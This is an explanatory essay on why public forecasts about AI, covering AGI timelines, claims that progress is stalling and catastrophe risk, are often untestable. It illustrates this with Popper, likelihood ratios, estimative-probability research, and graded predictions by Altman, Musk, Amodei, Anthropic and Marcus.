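# Unfalsifiable predictions about AI, and how to make forecasters commit themselves

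## What makes a prediction testable, and what makes it unfalsifiable?

Public forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern three questions: when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in most mental work; whether progress towards it is stalling; and whether advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Executives, scientists, investors and campaigners all make such forecasts, and governments and companies plan around them. People on every side accuse their opponents of making claims that no event could prove wrong.

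A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and unfalsifiable if none would. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, because one black swan would contradict it. An unfalsifiable claim is "Remarkable things lie ahead", since nobody can describe a future that would contradict it.

The idea goes back to Vienna in 1919, when, as the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled in *Science*, he became troubled by Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's psychology of inferiority feelings. Their admirers found confirmation everywhere. Popper applied the two psychological theories to a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save a child. Adler's theory attributes both acts to feelings of inferiority, which make the first man need to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt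 a rescue. Freud's theory explains the first act by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory failed to fit, and he came to see this as a weakness of both.

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun's edge should look slightly out of place. Astronomers could photograph those stars only during an eclipse, and Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919. If the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have failed. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and the more it rules out, the better. He added that a successful prediction supports a theory only if people without the theory would have expected something else. By that standard, a forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will write better code next year than this year gains very little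 support for their views, since nearly everybody expects it.

The prediction that machines will one day out-think people rules out nothing, because a believer can always wait longer. The prediction that they never will could be refuted by a single machine that did so. The sceptic who says "never" therefore takes the greater logical risk, unless they respond to such a machine by saying that it does not really think.

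### Why one outcome cannot refute a probability

Many forecasts about AI are probabilities, and Popper's test is hard to apply to them because only forecasts of 0% and 100% rule anything out. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. If none happens, the forecaster can fairly say that they gave that outcome a 90% chance. If one does, they can say that events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Neither outcome contradicts the forecast. Strictly speaking, more data can't contradict such a forecast either, since even a fair coin has a tiny chance of landing heads a hundred times in a row.

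Scientists get around the difficulty by agreeing to treat a hypothesis as refuted when they can repeatedly produce a result that is extremely improbable under it. This works for coins and gases, but not for predictions about the year 2100, because it will happen only once.

We can compare how probable two forecasters said an outcome was, instead of asking whether the outcome contradicts one forecast. The likelihood ratio is one forecaster's probability for that outcome divided by the other's. Suppose Ana gives a 16% chance that an AI-run cyberattack will black out a whole country before 2030, and Ben gives 8%.

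Ana gave the blackout twice the probability that Ben did, so if it happens, the likelihood ratio is 16/8 = 2 in her favour. Statisticians often convert such ratios into bits by taking the logarithm to base 2. A ratio of 1 is zero bits, because the outcome favours neither forecaster, a ratio of 2 is one bit, and a ratio of 4 is two bits. Ana would therefore gain one bit on Ben, and someone who had thought the two equally credible should then give odds of 2 to 1 on Ana, or about 67%.

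Now suppose there is no blackout. Ana gave that outcome 84% and Ben gave it 92%, so Ben gains log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. The same onlooker moves from 50% to about 52% in Ben's favour, a shift that hardly anyone would notice in their own opinions. It would take nearly eight such outcomes, on separate questions of the same kind, to cancel a single blackout.

The lopsidedness makes progress slow. If Ana's 16% is the right figure, then on average she gains 0.16 × 1 bit and loses 0.84 × 0.13 bits on each question, a net gain of about 0.05 bits. At that rate she needs some twenty independent questions to get one bit ahead, and nearly ninety before the odds reach 20 to 1. Compare two people who say 90% and 10%. Whatever happens, one of them gains more than three bits on the other in an afternoon. (Some of the scoring formulas that tournaments use simply add up logarithms like these.)

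Two people can give a dangerous event small probabilities that differ by a factor of two, watch years go by without it, and learn almost nothing about who was right, even though neither is being evasive. To find out, they need many questions on which their probabilities differ, preferably by a lot. A probability is therefore falsifiable only in a weaker sense than Einstein's predictions were, meaning that some observation would count heavily against it compared with a stated rival.

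### The parts of a testable prediction

A likelihood ratio needs two probabilities and an outcome that somebody can record. Public commentators often supply none of these. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that well-known pundits are skilled at appearing to make bold predictions without doing so, by describing a vivid scenario but leaving out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. A forecaster must state the event, the date and the probability, as well as the measure and the judge, because any dispute over the result will depend on those two.

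Here is an invented claim with all five parts: *There is a 70% chance that by 31 December 2029 an AI system will prepare small companies' annual accounts without human help. The test covers 100 companies drawn at random, and at least 90 sets of accounts must pass audit with no correction. Three auditors, whom the forecaster and a critic choose now, will decide by majority vote.* A bad result would embarrass the forecaster, who could avoid that embarrassment if any one of the parts were missing.

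| Part removed | What the forecaster now claims | The way out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI will transform accountancy by the end of 2029 | Almost any change in the trade counts as a transformation |
| Measure | AI will be able to do a small company's accounts by the end of 2029 | One showpiece success is enough, whatever the failure rate |
| Date | AI will pass the 100-company test | The answer is always "not yet" |
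| Probability | AI could pass the test by the end of 2029 | A pass looks like foresight, and a fail leaves "could" intact |
| Judge | The full claim, but with no auditors | The forecaster decides whether fixing a typing error is a "correction" |

Operationalizing a vague claim means replacing it with one that a stated measurement can show to be true or false on a stated date. The resolution criterion is the rule, set in advance, for what counts as the prediction coming true and who decides.

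Even a prediction with a good measure needs a judge. People tend to forget this, perhaps because a good measure seems to settle the matter by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that every test ends with people deciding to accept some statement of fact. He compared that decision to the verdict of a jury, which follows agreed rules but can be wrong, and which a later court can overturn. He also wanted the criteria for refutation set beforehand. Auditors who first meet in January 2030, when the results are known and they have friends on both sides, will be much worse judges than auditors who agreed on the meaning of "correction" three years earlier.

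A conditional forecast, such as "If the labs keep building bigger models and regulators stay out of the way, AI will pass the test", is testable as long as someone can tell whether the condition held. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, single out the phrase "all else equal" because all else is never equal outside a laboratory, and a forecaster who used the phrase can blame whatever changed for a wrong forecast.

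Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made a prediction about AI that had most of the features of a testable one. In the 1995 first edition of their textbook, they plotted the Elo rating (the standard numerical scale of chess strength) of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) retells the case and notes that most earlier forecasters had aimed at "machine intelligence" in general, for which no metric existed. It says that a forecast target commonly has to be well specified and possible to evaluate unambiguously to be worth much. But the easier a claim is to measure, the greater the risk that it has drifted away from what people were arguing about. Chess had a rating scale because it is a narrow, orderly domain, and a machine that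 beat Kasparov could not do other work, such as bookkeeping.

### What vague words hide

Of the five parts, the probability is the easiest to obscure in ordinary English. In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds he and his fellow estimators had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the rest in between.

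Kent and a colleague drew up a table to prevent this. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about twelve. The scale continued through "chances about even" to "almost certainly not" at 7%. Some of his colleagues loved it and others laughed. Those he called "poets" thought he was giving language a false precision, and he eventually dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary. Kent thought estimators hedged because they hate the moment of decision and look for an expression that seems to convey a definite meaning while relieving them of responsibility for it.

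In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what 41 expressions meant. He counted a consensus where at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Almost certainly" and "probably" met that standard easily. "Serious possibility" failed, with only 49% of the analysts within ten points of the most common answer and most replies ranging from 25% to 95%. "Could" and "might" also failed, as did "next few years", which matters for interpreting technology executives' predictions. 19% of respondents took that phrase to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five.

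Wark's survey suggests that some verbal forecasts are fairly precise. People largely agree on what "probably" means, so a forecaster who says that AI will "probably" do something by a given date has committed to roughly 60 to 80%. Softer words such as "may" are harder to test. "May" barely passed Wark's test, with readers taking it to mean around 50%, but a writer who is challenged can claim to have meant any probability above zero, even one in a million. Tetlock's example, quoted in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, is a confident forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow, which won't have been wrong if they stay away.

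Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, argued that famous commentators rarely make testable claims and can later present their vague ones as correct whatever happens. It is hard to know whether they do this on purpose, but that hardly matters for checking them. He proposed that politically balanced panels of readers translate the words into numbers and invite the pundits to object. When Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, wrote that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets", the panel read this as a probability between 70% and 99% and settled on 85%. Tetlock's superforecasters, people chosen for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, said 72%. The size of this disagreement depends heavily on the panel's choice of the midpoint. At 70%, Summers would have agreed with the superforecasters almost exactly,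 and at 99% he would have been nearly certain that inflation would fall below target. A translation is a guess about what somebody meant, so an author who dislikes the score can always say that the guess was wrong.

Avoiding numbers in forecasts can have serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). Kennedy took that to mean the odds were good. Defenders of verbal forecasts make the serious argument that numbers make hunches look more rigorous than they are, and US intelligence officials have given this as their reason for avoiding them.

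Friedman and colleagues also tested the reply directly. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts, which 1,832 people had made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, and rounded them into the coarser categories that verbal expressions imply. If the finer digits had been noise, rounding would not have reduced accuracy. It consistently did, across a broad range of forecasters. However, every question was precise enough for a judge to record the outcome, and every outcome was known within a few years. The result is therefore strong evidence against vagueness on questions like those, but weaker evidence that the difference between 10% and 15% is meaningful in forecasts about AI in 2100.

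Kent accepted that estimators sometimes cannot give a number. He reserved the word "possible" for matters that were neither certain nor impossible and about which the estimator could say nothing more. He did not allow "serious", "distinct" or any other adjective before "possibility", because the adjective hints at odds that the writer has declined to state.

### Four complaints that share one name

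People who call a claim about AI unfalsifiable may be making any of four complaints, some more serious than others.

A prediction may be unfalsifiable because it rules out no outcome. "AI will change society in ways we cannot yet imagine" is compatible with utopia, ruin and minor change. The fault here lies in the wording, so the author can usually fix it by supplying the missing details. Such a claim is not necessarily false. Popper thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, but that their clinical observations could not show it.

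A claim can also be definite but not yet due. The prediction that no AI system will hold legal title to land anywhere before 2060 is falsifiable, because a single case before then would refute it. However, a forecaster who expects to be retired or dead by the deadline risks little by being wrong, so it is fair to ask what the same view implies about next year.

Some predictions can be tested only when it is too late for the result to be useful. An engineer who warns that a dam will collapse in the next great flood has made a clear prediction, but the town would be foolish to wait for the flood to test it. So the engineer and the town look for earlier signs, such as seepage or cracks, about which the two sides make different predictions. Human extinction is a harder case because nobody would be left to collect the evidence, and there is much dispute about whether warnings of AI catastrophe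 have comparable early signs. The prediction that the dam will hold likewise gets its decisive test only in the flood, and reassurances about advanced AI are no better tested than warnings.

The last complaint is that when a forecaster's testable claim fails, the forecaster changes what it meant. Popper made this charge against the followers of Marx. He considered some of the theory's early predictions testable and in fact refuted, and said its defenders then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Tetlock and colleagues describe two standard defenses, that the predicted event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. For a study published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that those with a strong need for settled answers were especially reluctant to admit mistakes. He had to promise all the experts anonymity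 before they would take part.

It is sometimes legitimate to change one's mind about what a result means. Instruments err, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory. A forecaster who says "I was wrong about 2027, here is why, and here is what would show me wrong about 2029" has revised a prediction, while one who says "2027 was always meant loosely" has withdrawn it. The only reliable way to tell the two apart is to keep the original wording and its date on file.

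## How do predictions of when AGI will arrive avoid being checked?

Few prominent forecasts of AGI can be clearly judged right or wrong, even when they give a date. Some forecasters leave "AGI" undefined, or write "could", which readers take to mean "will". Others announce a new date as the old one approaches, choose a measure after seeing the result, or point to a success that only their own staff can see.

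### What counts as AGI

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as predicting that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Altman gave a date, and "probably" puts the chance above a half, but he did not define AGI in that statement. If by 2029 AI can write code better than every programmer but can't run a restaurant, Altman and a critic could both claim to have been right.

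Definitions can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. The review adds that people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still often disagree widely, so better definitions would settle only part of the dispute.

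Some forecasters do define AGI. The programmer Victor Taelin said in 2024 that he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he could. Few people would call that AGI, but the claim could be checked, and Taylor marked it false. In 2025 another forecaster, David Patterson, saw "zero chance" that AGI, which he defined as AI capable of doing all jobs, would fail to arrive by the end of 2026. A single outcome can refute a forecast of 100%, and this one has less than a month left.

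### "Will" on the website, "could" in the letter

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on its website that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The page summarised a formal submission to the White House, in which Anthropic (2025) had written that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The submission's window ends most of a year later, in "2027" rather than "early 2027". If no such systems emerge by the end of 2027, the website's prediction will have been wrong, but the submission's won't, because Anthropic wrote there only that they "could" emerge.

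Elsewhere in the submission Anthropic committed itself more firmly, writing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. Four days after the date on the submission, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a better forecast than either document contains. The Council on Foreign Relations' transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) records him as 70 or 80% confident that AI as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields, and able to do any remote work, would arrive within two, three or "maybe four years". That forecast is the best starting point for judging in March 2029 whether Amodei was right, though people usually repeat the headline date of 2026 or 2027.

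"Could" is sometimes the honest word. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 15% chance shouldn't write "will". But they could write "15%".

### Always about a year away

Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has forecast AI smarter than any human in each of the last three years. In April 2024 he expected it "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that it might arrive by the end of 2026 "and no later than next year" (Crowdfund Insider, 2026, *Elon Musk Predicts AI Smarter Than Humanity by 2030*). He had previously been sure it would arrive by the end of 2026, but now called that only a possibility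 and moved the limit to 2027.

Each of these forecasts is fairly easy to test. A single activity at which some person still beats every AI is enough to refute the 2025 one. Taylor graded the 2024 forecast "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. Musk avoids being checked because the audience hears only the latest date. PPC Land's *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk* described the Davos timeline as an acceleration from earlier industry forecasts, but it was one to two years later than Musk's own forecast of April 2024.

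It is reasonable for forecasters to change a date if they acknowledge the old one. The AI 2027 team, who wrote a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, have published revised dates for their milestones. A forecaster who mentions only the new date can keep the goal roughly the same distance away without having to admit a mistake. Musk's predicted date was about twenty months away in April 2024, and between eleven and twenty-three months away in January 2026.

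### Ninety per cent of which code?

Amodei made his best-known forecast at the same event on 10 March 2025, when he was asked about jobs. He said that "we are not far from the world" in which AI "is writing 90 percent of the code", and that he thought we would be there in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure.

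The first part of Amodei's forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of the code, is better than most because it gives a number and a window, from 10 June to 10 September 2025. "I think we'll be there" is also a real commitment. The second part is hedged with "may", which the press dropped at once. A picture caption in Fortune (2025) said that AI would be writing all code within a year. Fortune also reported the 90% as a share of "all the code produced", but Amodei had said only "the code", and whether he was right depends on what that covers.

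On the narrowest reading, the forecast covers some teams at Anthropic. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research concluded that AI was writing around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams. Merged lines are those accepted into a codebase that colleagues use. On this reading, the forecast came true roughly on time.

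If "the code" means everything merged at Anthropic, the forecast failed. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of it in October 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic put the company-wide share at 70 to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports more than 80% for May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei was right that a huge change was coming, but he expected it too soon.

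A third reading also includes code that never gets merged, such as experiments and one-off scripts. Greenblatt thought the share measured this way was probably closer to 90% than to 50% in autumn 2025, though it was hard to measure. The Decoder reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic's leaders estimated it at more than 90%.

Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was clearly wrong across the software industry. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reached that conclusion in 2025, and later survey results support it. DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written. The average was about 30% in the first quarter of 2026, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, and a preliminary 51.9% in the second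 quarter, according to its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. Developers' estimates of their own work may be well off, but not by enough to make the forecast correct.

Anyone can inspect open-source software, but evidence from it counts only the AI use that leaves a trace. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for signs of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change code by themselves, in 129,134 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found them in an estimated 16 to 23%. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind widely used software and found that 5.32% of the changes made in July 2026 explicitly declared AI help. That figure is a minimum, since many developers don't declare their AI use.

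Percentages of code can also mislead because AI adds to the total amount of code. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) points out that people use AI to write programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If a million people each ask for a throwaway app, AI's share of the world's code rises sharply even though professional programmers type as much as before. Greenblatt's proposed test deals with this by counting extra code only if it is the sort of code Anthropic's employees might have written themselves, and by excluding data that AI systems generate to train other AI systems.

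Amodei has several times judged his own forecast that AI would write 90% of code. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that people thought the forecast was wrong, but that within Anthropic and some companies it worked with "that is absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", but that it was "a very weak criterion". He said people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

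That last complaint is fair. In the March 2025 transcript, he says that programmers would become more productive for as long as some pieces of the work still needed a person. But the transcript doesn't support the phrase "at least at some places", because the original sentence isn't limited to some places.

Taylor marked the forecast false "in the relevant sense" because, he argued, the number of lines is not a relevant metric. In this case the critic chose the measure after the deadline. Lines of code are a poor guide to useful work, but they are the most natural meaning of "90 percent of the code", and a grader who can switch to a harder measure after the deadline can mark any forecast false. Greenblatt makes a stronger case against Amodei because he accepts lines of code as the measure, and even accepts that the forecast was only about Anthropic, and still finds it false.

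Greenblatt also worked out how much the miss should count against Amodei. If Amodei's best guess was four and a half months, that implied about a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. Greenblatt had expected failure and estimated that he would have gained a little over one bit on Amodei, meaning he would have given failure slightly more than twice Amodei's 35%. One bit, or odds of 2 to 1 in Greenblatt's favour, is a modest penalty. His larger complaint was that Amodei had not plainly admitted the miss.

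Outsiders could not have settled the matter, because only Anthropic can count the lines in its own codebase. Greenblatt had to rely partly on private conversations with employees. One employee had told a conference that the figure was 90%, which Greenblatt came to believe was untrue. He suggested that Anthropic publish the number in a formal document, such as a new model's technical report, and explain exactly how it was measured. The figure for May 2026 partly does this, since it is for a specific month and for merged code. Anthropic also conceded that engineers' eightfold increase in merged lines "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, and the company thinks the true figure is a little lower.

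### "Powerful AI" falls due

Anthropic forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 and listed four properties it would have, which should make the forecast easier to check than one about "AGI". It is now December 2026, so readers can compare the list with existing AI.

The first property is intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. AI has reached this level in mathematics, where it was used in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. The evidence in biology is weaker. In November OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models had designed proteins that showed signs of binding to their targets in the laboratory. This is skilled work, but not clearly at the level of a laureate.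 Anthropic did not say how many disciplines count as "most", or who should judge whether an AI matches a prizewinner.

AI largely has the second property, the ability to use every interface that a person doing digital work can use. Current systems handle text, sound and video, browse the web and operate a mouse and keyboard. The third property is working alone on complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks". AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they meet the shorter end of that range in at least one field. It is unclear whether the range refers to the time the AI spends or the time a person would need, which matters when an AI can do a day's work in minutes.

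The fourth property is the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections, but Anthropic did not specify how skilled the model must be. Engineers could already connect a language model to a robot arm when Anthropic published the list. A model that sent the arm one correct command would arguably satisfy the wording, and so would a model that ran a factory.

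Anthropic could therefore declare success today on a loose reading of the forecast, though it still has a long way to go on a strict one. Greenblatt saw this problem a year ahead, in a November 2025 article for Redwood Research. He went back to the Amodei essay that the forecast rests on, which sets a much higher bar. In that essay, powerful AI does everything a remote worker can do, with more skill than the most capable people in the world, and its owners can run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such AI could automate AI research almost completely, as well as most remote scientific work and most remote office jobs. He proposed that everyone should call the forecast false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027.

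He also worked backwards to milestones that Anthropic should expect if it was right: research engineers working almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and AI doing virtually all research engineering by December. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the gain. That is a large acceleration, but well short of AI doing the engineering alone. Greenblatt's own, milder prediction was that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full day, which it seems to do already.

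The forecast has a few months left. "Early 2027" suggests March, Greenblatt's test allows until July, and the submission to the White House allows until December. Amodei's prediction also seems to have moved slightly later. According to Sarma and colleagues, he predicted at Davos in January 2026 that models would reach Nobel level in several fields within one to two years, which could mean January 2028.

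### What past forecasts can tell us

Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025. She judged one correct, one partially correct and the other ten false, mostly false or probably false. Nearly all the failures overestimated AI. The exception was Taylor's own prediction that language models would fail at a word puzzle, which they learned to solve. The one correct prediction came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who said that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks he had helped to draw up.

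Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think that AI will soon be impressive. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that five in six AI forecasts are false. A separate comparison in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* supports her. It compares public statements about human-level AI with surveys of similar people, who gave dates because they were asked. About half the surveys gave dates about a decade later than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates.

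Taylor also prefers specific predictions because she can grade them, which favours vague forecasters. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, and AI first solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, eleven months after his deadline. A forecaster who had said that AI "could soon transform mathematics" would now seem to have been right. Greenblatt worried that his article on Amodei would teach executives not to make specific predictions, and promised to go out of his way to praise those who made them.

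In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that 34% of those they classed as expert put it 16 to 25 years ahead. They mention that forecasters may choose such a date because it makes their work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their careers. The pattern is only weak evidence of evasion, since someone who sincerely expects AI in twenty years would give the same date. They also tested the popular theory that experts predict AI just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

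Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction as one recording whether the person was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by occupation, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside the field. So the groups do differ, though the numbers in each are small. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original finding, as do Sarma and colleagues (2026).

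Sarma and colleagues also state that there are "no resolved forecasts" of AGI by which to judge anyone's calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities match what happens. Armstrong and Sotala did count 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed without human-level AI. But most old forecasts came without probabilities, and all those resolved so far have the same outcome. They can show that some people were too early, but not whether those who say 20% are better judges than those who say 60%. Success on short-term questions may not help much either, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, someone who is well calibrated about next year's test scores may still be badly calibrated about AGI.

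### Four claims made testable

The probabilities, tests and judges in the last column of the table below are examples. The forecasters might reasonably prefer others, but they would need to choose them before the result was known.

| Claim | What it lacks | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: AGI will probably arrive during this president's term | A definition of AGI, and a judge | There is a 60% chance that by 20 January 2029 one AI system will do at least 90 of 100 desk jobs, drawn at random from an official list of occupations, as well as a typical employee. Judges whom Altman and a critic choose now will compare a month's work. |
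| Musk: AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | A test of "smarter", and a probability | There is an 80% chance that by 31 December 2027 one AI system will beat the best human entrant in all of 20 contests, ranging from chemistry to comedy writing. Musk and a critic choose the contests and judges now, and one defeat counts as failure. |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of the code in three to six months | Whose code, what counts as code, and an outside count | There is a 65% chance that AI will write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase in September 2025. An outside auditor will count them, leaving out generated training data. |
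| Anthropic: powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | A probability, and a pass mark for "most disciplines" | There is a 50% chance that by 31 March 2027 AI systems will carry on Anthropic's AI research for a month without human help, at least as fast as its staff did in 2025. METR will decide. |

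## How do claims that AI has reached its limits avoid being checked?

Forecasts that AI is about to stall can be as hard to check as forecasts that it is about to surpass all humans. People who say that AI has reached its limits usually mean one of three things, and often defend one with evidence for another.

The scaling claim is that training larger models on more data, with more computing power, no longer makes them better. A larger model would count against this claim if it improved as much as earlier increases in size had led people to expect. The never claim is that some kind of AI, usually a language model (a program trained to predict the next piece of a text), can never do some particular thing. One AI of that kind doing it would refute the claim. The slow-change claim is that even very capable AI will take decades to change work and society. This claim would be weakened if most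 insurers had AI handle most of their customers' claims within two years.

Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false. Models could stop improving tomorrow and still transform offices that have barely begun to use them. Many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025, and some took this as support for the claim that change will be slow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists best known for defending that claim, told such readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they might have misunderstood it.

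### Marcus's wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, is the basis of nearly all current AI. The title is unqualified, but in the text Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and were "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. He did not say when returns would diminish or by how much.

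A prediction of "diminishing returns" rules out very little, because believers in scaling expect them too. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11%. To contradict this formula, a sceptic has to say that returns will diminish faster than it implies.

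Marcus was more specific, saying that scaling was faltering on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Scores for common sense soon rose. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 95.3% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 85.5% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible ending to an everyday scene. Reasoning improved too, and in July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. On truthfulness, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding popular falsehoods before it was trained on human feedback, and that most of the gain came from that training. Marcus was therefore close to right about the effect of size alone, but wrong if he meant that developers had no other way to make progress.

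He also pointed to NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which a program built from hand-written rules had just beaten the best neural networks by a score of 3 to 1. The game was still hard for language models in late 2024, when Davide Paglieri and colleagues tested them on it for their BALROG benchmark. The best model got less than 2% of the way through on average.

Gary Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" opens with radiology, where both sides confused how well AI performs with whether it replaces people. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones. The prediction is a claim about ability with a deadline, but the advice follows only if hospitals also change quickly. Marcus replied that not a single radiologist had lost their job to AI by 2022, which is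 good evidence against the advice but doesn't show how well the software reads scans.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". Parts of it support him, such as his argument that measures of word prediction do not capture "genuine comprehension". But on this reading only AGI could count against the essay, whereas readers of the title would expect progress to slow soon. A reader pointed out in a comment thread on Marcus's newsletter that GPT-4 came out a year after the essay. In the same thread, Marcus blamed Altman for turning the argument into one about AGI, because Altman had written "AGI is going to be wild" within an hour of the release of the image generator DALL-E. Marcus had a point, since Altman had not defined AGI either.

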